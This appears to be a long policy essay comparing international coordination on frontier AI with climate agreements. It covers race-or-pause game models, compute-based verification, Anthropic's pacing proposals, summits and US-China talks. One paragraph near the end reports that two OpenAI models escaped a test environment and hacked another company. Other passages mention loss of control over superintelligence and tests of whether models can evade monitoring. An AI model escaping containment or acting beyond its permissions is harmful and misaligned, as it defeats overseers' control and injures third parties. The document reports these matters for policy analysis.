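If the rival races, the state does better by racing too, because it faces the danger either way. If the rival pauses, the state does better by racing only when 5 − 20p is more than 3, which means p is below 0.1.

At p = 0.05, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone gets 4 instead of 3, so both race and end up with 1 each. At p = 0.2, it becomes an assurance game. A state that races alone gets only 1, so it would rather pause if its rival does, but both may still race out of mistrust and end up with −2 each.

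The two games need different remedies. At p = 0.05, proof that the rival has paused doesn't remove the temptation to race, so an agreement holds only if breaking it carries a penalty of more than 1. At p = 0.2, neither side wants to break the agreement, but each needs confidence that the other is keeping it. Pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival pauses is above 0.1/p, which is 50% at p = 0.2 and 83% at p = 0.12.

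If one state believes p is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.2, the first will race, and the second will then race as well. Inspections can't fix this, because they would only confirm that the first state is racing. The second state would have to penalise the first or persuade it that the danger is greater than it thinks. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore also implies disagreement about whether an agreement needs penalties or mainly verification.

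There is disagreement about which game governments are in. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it is an assurance game, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper starts from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if its owner lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government.

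Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might race despite knowing all this. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision.

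Their argument is most persuasive to people who accept the premise that AI would give a decisive military advantage. A government that hopes only for faster growth and somewhat better weapons could reject that premise, see little danger and continue developing AI.

The opposite view is that AI is a lasting prisoner's dilemma. According to *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), climate cooperation gets easier over time because the damage becomes visible and countries deal with one another repeatedly. A lead in AI might instead keep growing, and the first country to reach human-level general AI might win permanently. This comparison is too hopeful about climate, since three decades of repeated talks and visible damage haven't produced a lasting decline in emissions. The post also concedes that winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds, which racing makes less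 likely.

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model of the same choice. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none, and they measure the harm of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. A harm of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

| Situation | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
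|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Harm below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some of the benefit | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the result is harder to predict | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so governments that believed the 15% figure would pause without any treaty. Presumably they don't believe it. The model also makes pausing more attractive by assuming that a state that pauses can still win later, so its "pause" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban.

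In the model, when one state is well ahead, it can also pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs of growing concern. But the British think tank Chatham House finds political leaders moving the other way, with the American government trying to shield its AI industry from regulation.

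### How the obstacles compare

| | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments whose agreement is essential | Dozens | Two, for now |
| What a country gains by not cooperating | Cheaper energy | Possibly military and economic dominance |
| Time between action and benefit | Decades | Perhaps a few years |
| Where serious danger begins | Uncertain, on an agreed scale | Uncertain, with no agreed scale |
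| Alternative to the harmful activity | Often cheap | None with the same abilities |
| How outsiders can check | Fuel records and measurements of the air | Chips and data centres, but only roughly |

The clearest advantage for AI is the small number of countries involved. The United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world, according to Chatham House, which puts private American investment at $110 billion in 2025 and Chinese investment at $98 billion. In Barrett's model of repeated games, threats to stop cooperating are more credible when there are only two or three countries. Two governments could also make a deal without the agreement of nearly 200 others. But the UN's AI talks require consensus, so they risk the same weak compromises as the climate talks.

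Because only two countries are essential, though, either can prevent an agreement. Kyoto went ahead without the United States, but an AI treaty without it would cover few of the leading developers. Trade penalties could work against a small country that refused to join, since a few companies supply most of the advanced chips and governments could cut off its supply. They would hardly work against the United States, where most of those companies are based.

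### Whether a country that slows down loses its lead

The AI counterpart of carbon leakage is the fear that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would simply overtake them.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, but Chinese companies save time by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copying methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without these shortcuts they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

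The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By that rough estimate, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their seven-month lead.

This free-riding is unusual because a slowdown by the leader also slows the countries that rely on its work. The United States therefore has more room to act alone than the usual argument about China allows. However, the evidence on distillation is thin, and the advantage would last only while Chinese companies needed someone to follow. A seven-month lead also leaves little room for a pause of several years.

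### Years instead of decades

Negotiators may have little time to agree on rules for frontier AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force. An AI treaty that took as long would probably regulate methods that developers had stopped using.

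The speed also removes one of the obstacles to climate policy, because if the danger is only five years away, the people who give something up by pausing are mostly the people the pause protects. The discount rate hardly matters either. Damage of $1 trillion in five years is worth $822 billion today at 4% and $713 billion at 7%, a far smaller proportional difference than over a century. Politicians might still neglect the danger, as American governments neglected flood defences that would have paid off within a decade.

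In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think society will change more slowly. For example, a medicine designed by a model would still need years of clinical trials. If they are right, governments have more time to deal with effects that depend on people adopting AI. But a hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI.

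### An unknown danger line

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated when they knew the threshold for catastrophe and failed to cooperate when they didn't. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and researchers don't have an agreed scale comparable to degrees of warming for expressing that threshold.

Suppose catastrophe lies at one of the next 20 steps in capability, each equally likely. A state gains 2 from every step it takes and loses 20 if it reaches the dangerous one. The first step has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, for an expected loss of 1, so it looks worth taking. Each safe step leaves fewer that could be the dangerous one, which makes the next step riskier, but the expected loss doesn't reach 2 until the eleventh step. A state that weighs each step separately will therefore take the first ten, which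 together carry a 50% chance of catastrophe. If it also counted its rival's loss of 20, the expected loss from the first step would already equal the gain.

Uncertainty about who would win has the opposite effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the race is less predictable, speeding up does less to improve a state's chance of winning, so pausing becomes more attractive. Governments that want restraint should therefore try to find out where the danger begins, but they gain nothing by convincing rivals that one side is sure to win.

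### No solar panel for AI

Cheap solar power gives a country a selfish reason to burn less coal, but a country that gives up more advanced AI has no equivalent substitute to buy. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a set of narrow systems, each better than people at one kind of task, might bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI. A government could have a system that designs medicines without having one that can also hack computers. But a government that wants general AI for its military value would find narrow systems a poor substitute, and nobody has shown that they would be as cheap and useful as the general models already on sale.

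Technical progress, such as better solar panels, makes a climate agreement cheaper to keep, but better training methods make it cheaper to break an AI agreement.

Companies have as much reason to resist limits on AI as on emissions. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to carry out and enforce its AI law, which France and Germany had lobbied to weaken. The technology industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels reached $175 million in 2025.

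A limit on future models would do less immediate harm to frontier AI companies than a coal phase-out does to a mining company, because they could keep selling the models they have. But much of their investment pays off only if AI keeps improving, so a limit could still cause them large losses.

### What inspectors could measure

Verification worked fairly well in climate policy, even though countries' promises were weak. Governments can estimate fossil emissions from records of the fuel people burn. Scientists can also check for some gases in the air, which is how they detected illegal CFC-11, but training an AI model leaves no such trace.

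The nearest equivalent is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Some laws and proposals use a threshold of 10^26 operations. If one advanced chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, so inspectors could in principle look for large collections of chips and check what they are doing.

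The threshold has missed some of the most capable models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Consistent with this, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration.

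Anthropic now wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. That would cover more models, but training one at the new threshold takes only about 2,900 chips for 100 days, which is much easier to hide. If better methods cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year, the same model would need about 110 chips after three years. A carbon treaty would face a similar problem if coal plants became smaller and easier to hide every year.

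*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations, and that methods introduced in 2026 had cut the compute required to about a third. If he is right, inspectors could still monitor the largest projects, but the models they missed would become steadily more capable. Katzke and Futerman had based their optimism about verification on the need for enormous data centres, and warned that more efficient algorithms could make control harder.

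### Measuring the models themselves

Inspectors could measure what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

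Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but showed that this one misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
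| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that companies under such a limit could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or use the time to find better training methods.

Kaplan would combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures come closer to the actual danger, but inspectors would need access to a company's models, staff and records. Outsiders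 cannot even confirm when a company starts a training run, as the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out about a delay Anthropic announced.

Anthropic let METR see internal data for its assessment but then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. A rival government would probably want more than that before it stopped its own programme.

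Katzke and Futerman explain this difficulty using research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Showing inspectors how a company trains its best model could give away its lead, a far greater risk than showing them how much coal a power station burns. Chatham House doubts that China would let third parties examine confidential models and training methods. It also sees little reason for the United States to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home.

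### Preparing for harm instead of preventing it

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that slowing AI down should be the main defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and argue that resilience must become central to managing AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage that AI can do, for example by fixing weaknesses in software before attackers find them, and they call it the most neglected part of managing these risks. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but don't support it as an end in itself.

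The resilience approach of Kapoor and colleagues avoids much of the coordination problem. A country that secures its own hospitals gets most of the benefit, just as a country that builds a sea wall does, so it has less reason to wait for others. It also doesn't need to know what a rival is doing in secret data centres. Resilience is less convincing as a defence against a superintelligence that nobody controls, but Kapoor and colleagues don't assume that AI progress will lead to one.

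Better defences could also make racing more tempting. In the pause-or-race example, suppose they halve the harm from a catastrophe from 20 to 10. Racing while the other state pauses is then better than pausing if p is below 0.2, instead of 0.1. At p = 0.15, the defences help two states that would have raced anyway, who get 0.5 each instead of −1. But two states that trusted each other enough to pause would have got 3 each, and now both have a reason to race.

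## International coordination on AI so far, and the lessons drawn from climate

Governments have been meeting about the dangers of frontier AI since 2023, but no international agreement yet limits how capable a model anyone may build. They have issued declarations, set up a scientific panel and heard calls for a framework. They had reached about the same stage on climate change by 1990, two years before signing the climate convention.

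### Summits, declarations and the UN

Britain hosted the first AI summit, and three more followed:

| Summit | Main result |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to set their own limits on acceptable risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | The US and Britain refused to sign the declaration |
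| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary commitments, mostly about spreading AI's benefits |

The organisers dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name after Bletchley. The promises AI companies made in Seoul work much like the national pledges under the Paris Agreement, since each company decides what level of risk is too high and whether its models have reached it.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where the panel presents yearly reports. The Dialogue's first two sessions were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*. Neither body can restrict what companies build. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 votes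 to 2. In the climate talks, a US objection could have been enough to block the appointments.

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that sign it promise to disclose their models' known risks, build in ways to shut the models down and let qualified outsiders test them. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). The French announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

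Six countries and ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call at first, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

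At a summit in Barbados that Macron addressed by video on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he asked only that countries begin discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall under his successor.

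He wants the framework to rest on principles, as the 1992 climate convention did. That convention left binding emissions limits to later agreements, and the Kyoto Protocol's limits took effect 13 years later.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

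The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, so nobody outside the room can check what either side promised. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

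None of this slows the development of AI. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. On 16 November, days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

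### What happened when one company slowed down

While governments held talks, some AI companies considered slowing down on their own. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* does not call for an immediate slowdown, but it says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They face the same free-rider problem as countries cutting emissions, and they are also racing each other.

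The signatories didn't all agree on the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global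 Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. It had also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend).

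Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect using a model of AI progress built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the model, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can start with better methods.

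A waiting period does more, because it applies to every new generation of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar calculation for superintelligence:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
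| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The two analyses both use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other. The model forecasts something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. It is easier to accept that the waits achieve so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one sits idle. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

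The six-week delay is also a weak test of whether a company will make sacrifices alone. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, the company gives up little of its lead. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and that it released new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay.

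Less demanding steps have spread between companies. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for outside evaluators, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither has provided everything an employee would see. This is more like countries copying one another's solar subsidies than making deep emissions cuts, because a company gives up little by admitting evaluators and may gain trust.

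Companies that want to slow down together face an obstacle that countries don't, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

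### Starting with a few countries or with all of them

Amodei would begin with democracies, while Guterres wants every country included from the start. Guterres's approach risks repeating a problem from the climate talks, where a few oil producers could block the decisions that mattered most.

But small groups have a poor record too unless they give outsiders a reason to join. The group of countries with Kyoto targets shrank. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders and paid poorer members' costs of complying. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the first day, and every country eventually joined. A coalition of democracies that limited its own AI companies and did nothing else would resemble Kyoto more than Montreal. It would also invite the US Senate's objection to Kyoto, that China was exempt.

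The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could start by themselves, as they have with the incident channel. They could reach a deal sooner than the whole world could, but everyone else might have to live with its terms, so smaller countries have reason to dislike this approach. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe that rich countries wrote most of the new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Poorer countries had little say, though the crisis had hurt them too.

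### Chips and markets as penalties

Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Withholding chips looks like a good way to penalise a country that refuses to cooperate.

Countries could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by joining, but China can't get the best American chips by accepting limits on its AI, so the export controls give it no reason to accept any. If the United States offered the chips in return for limits, China would gain by signing as long as it valued the chips more than what it gave up.

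Offering the chips as a reward would restore the incentive, but China could take them and then break the agreement. The offer may also lose value. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the second-tier chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost more as others joined, whereas China will need American chips less as its own improve.

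Macron's version is closer to the ozone treaty. He argues that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, so any company that accepted them could enter. But the principles are so general that a company could sign without changing much. If Europe made them strict, it would probably face American retaliation, as governments that supported the shipping charge did.

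### Waiting for the key states

A treaty can also specify that it takes effect only once certain countries have joined. Anthropic applied a similar idea to companies in June 2026, when it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

If a treaty binds states only once all of them have signed, no state has to stop first. In the earlier example of two states that can pause or race, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, both race and get 1 each. Under such a treaty, signing is safe, because a state that signs alone can keep racing, and if both sign, each gets 3. The clause therefore makes joining easy, whereas joining was the hard part in Barrett's climate model. It doesn't make the agreement easy to keep, because a state that secretly raced while the other paused would get 4 instead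 of 3.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for at least 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. This rule gave Russia a reason to join, but it did nothing to discourage Canada from withdrawing later. An AI treaty would need a second clause, as well as a threshold like this, that released every party if the United States or China withdrew.

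A treaty that requires certain countries to join may never take effect, because one of them may never join. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, and the United States and China are among the states that haven't ratified it. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about Anthropic's June pledge, which the company would never have to keep if one rival refused. Requiring two countries instead of 44 would be safer, but either could still stop the treaty.

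### What a scientific panel can do

The UN's new panel on AI follows the example of the IPCC, the climate science panel that governments set up in 1988. Guterres hopes the AI panel will help countries anticipate problems and make informed decisions. Emissions kept rising for decades after the IPCC began reporting, so agreement on the science isn't enough to make governments act.

The ozone treaty's panels achieved more, partly because they told governments which tighter limits industry could meet. An AI panel with the same role would tell governments which safety tests developers can already run and which restrictions they could meet, but the UN panel has no existing limits that it could advise governments to tighten.

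It also depends on companies for much of its evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies still run most technical evaluations of models and have commercial reasons to withhold what they learn. Climate scientists, by contrast, could measure the air without an oil company's permission. Evaluators inside the companies could help, provided they can share what they find. A yearly report may also describe models that companies have already replaced, though it could still be useful on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which kinds of safety test predict problems.

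### Limits that someone can measure

Many proposals would tie restrictions to what a model can do. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an international body to help set protocols for new models, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

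In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated when they knew the real threshold for danger, but negotiators would choose any limit on AI capabilities themselves. Governments also chose the 1.5°C limit on warming. They are about to miss it even though anyone can measure warming, partly because the limit applies to the whole world and no single country is responsible for exceeding it. The ozone treaty limited how much of each chemical each country could make and use, so governments knew who was responsible when a limit was exceeded.

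A limit on individual models would at least make it clear who is responsible for complying, because each model has a developer. Deciding what to measure is harder, because computing power is only a rough indicator of a model's danger, whereas carbon dioxide causes the harm directly.

Lifland doubts that capability thresholds are the right tool yet. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials couldn't avoid disputed judgement calls about whether a model was safe enough. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check, but it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research. It would also become less effective every year as methods improved.

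The ozone treaty's first targets were too weak, but members could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty. Amodei's waiting period is similar, since a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. A rough limit that officials can correct quickly is probably more useful than a better one that takes seven years to negotiate.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding cooperation on AI close to impossible for now. They argue that a crisis could change this, just as the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to international safety rules that Cold War tensions had blocked. They therefore recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, give their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond, and build ways to shut models down.

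Their three case studies explain why the preparation matters:

| Crisis | International response | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | New banking rules and a stronger oversight board | Every major economy suffered, and the necessary institutions already existed |
| WannaCry computer attack, 2017 | Very little | No international institution had authority or a plan |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Mostly separate national policies | Poor preparation and weak cooperation |

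Even an expensive shock can leave international rules almost unchanged, as happened after the WannaCry ransomware attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost around $8 billion.

The ozone story fits their argument well. In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. When British scientists reported the Antarctic hole two months later, negotiators already had a place to meet and a treaty to which they could add limits. Climate change is less encouraging, because decades of disasters haven't produced a similar breakthrough.

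In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, and similar cases came up in the discussion of the US-China incident channel. The incident has not led to binding international limits. A larger disaster might, but three case studies aren't enough to tell how large it would have to be. It might also hurt either the US or China much more than the other, or raise suspicions of an attack at first, and then the two governments would have less reason to trust each other than before.

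A more serious problem with the plan is that the first real crisis could be a loss of control over a very capable system, after which there may be no chance to write better rules. This is a reason to seek limits now as well, though Wilkinson and colleagues would reply that governments are unwilling to agree to them. Drafting a treaty in advance takes little effort either way.

### The case against binding limits

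Some opponents of international limits on AI think the climate comparison is flawed, because burning less coal deprives people of little if clean energy is cheap, while slowing AI could deprive them of medicines. Trump says regulation would "destroy the tremendous potential" of the technology. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so his view also implies that delay would do harm.

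Suppose faster medical progress from AI would save a million lives a year, so that a two-year delay would mean two million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability of human extinction by one in 4,000. Anyone who accepts even a few percent risk, and thinks the extra time would reduce it noticeably, should be willing to wait, while someone who considers extinction far-fetched, or expects companies to waste the time, should not. Few people dispute the value of the medicines, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk and how much delay would reduce it.

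Critics are partly right that limits protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei doesn't say who would restrain the officials who could stop a model. Amodei does want a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but how well it worked would depend on the people running it.

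Mandatory audits would probably burden a small company at the frontier more than a large one. A waiting period wouldn't, because it would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, so it would hold back the leaders while others caught up. A rule also isn't necessarily bad because a company supports it out of self-interest. American CFC makers had selfish reasons for accepting international limits, and the ozone treaty still worked.

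The hardest objection is that rivals might not comply. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. Even if nobody cheated, a country that slowed down alone could lose its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days and China didn't slow down at all, the delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. China would probably slow somewhat, since its companies learn from American models, but the year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the whole lead.

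Amodei concludes that the United States should slow down only as far as its lead allows, and use chip controls to extend that lead. Lifland starts from the same shortage of time but concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. But if talks failed after three months and China had kept going at full speed, the United States would have given up a quarter to a half of a 6-to-12-month lead.
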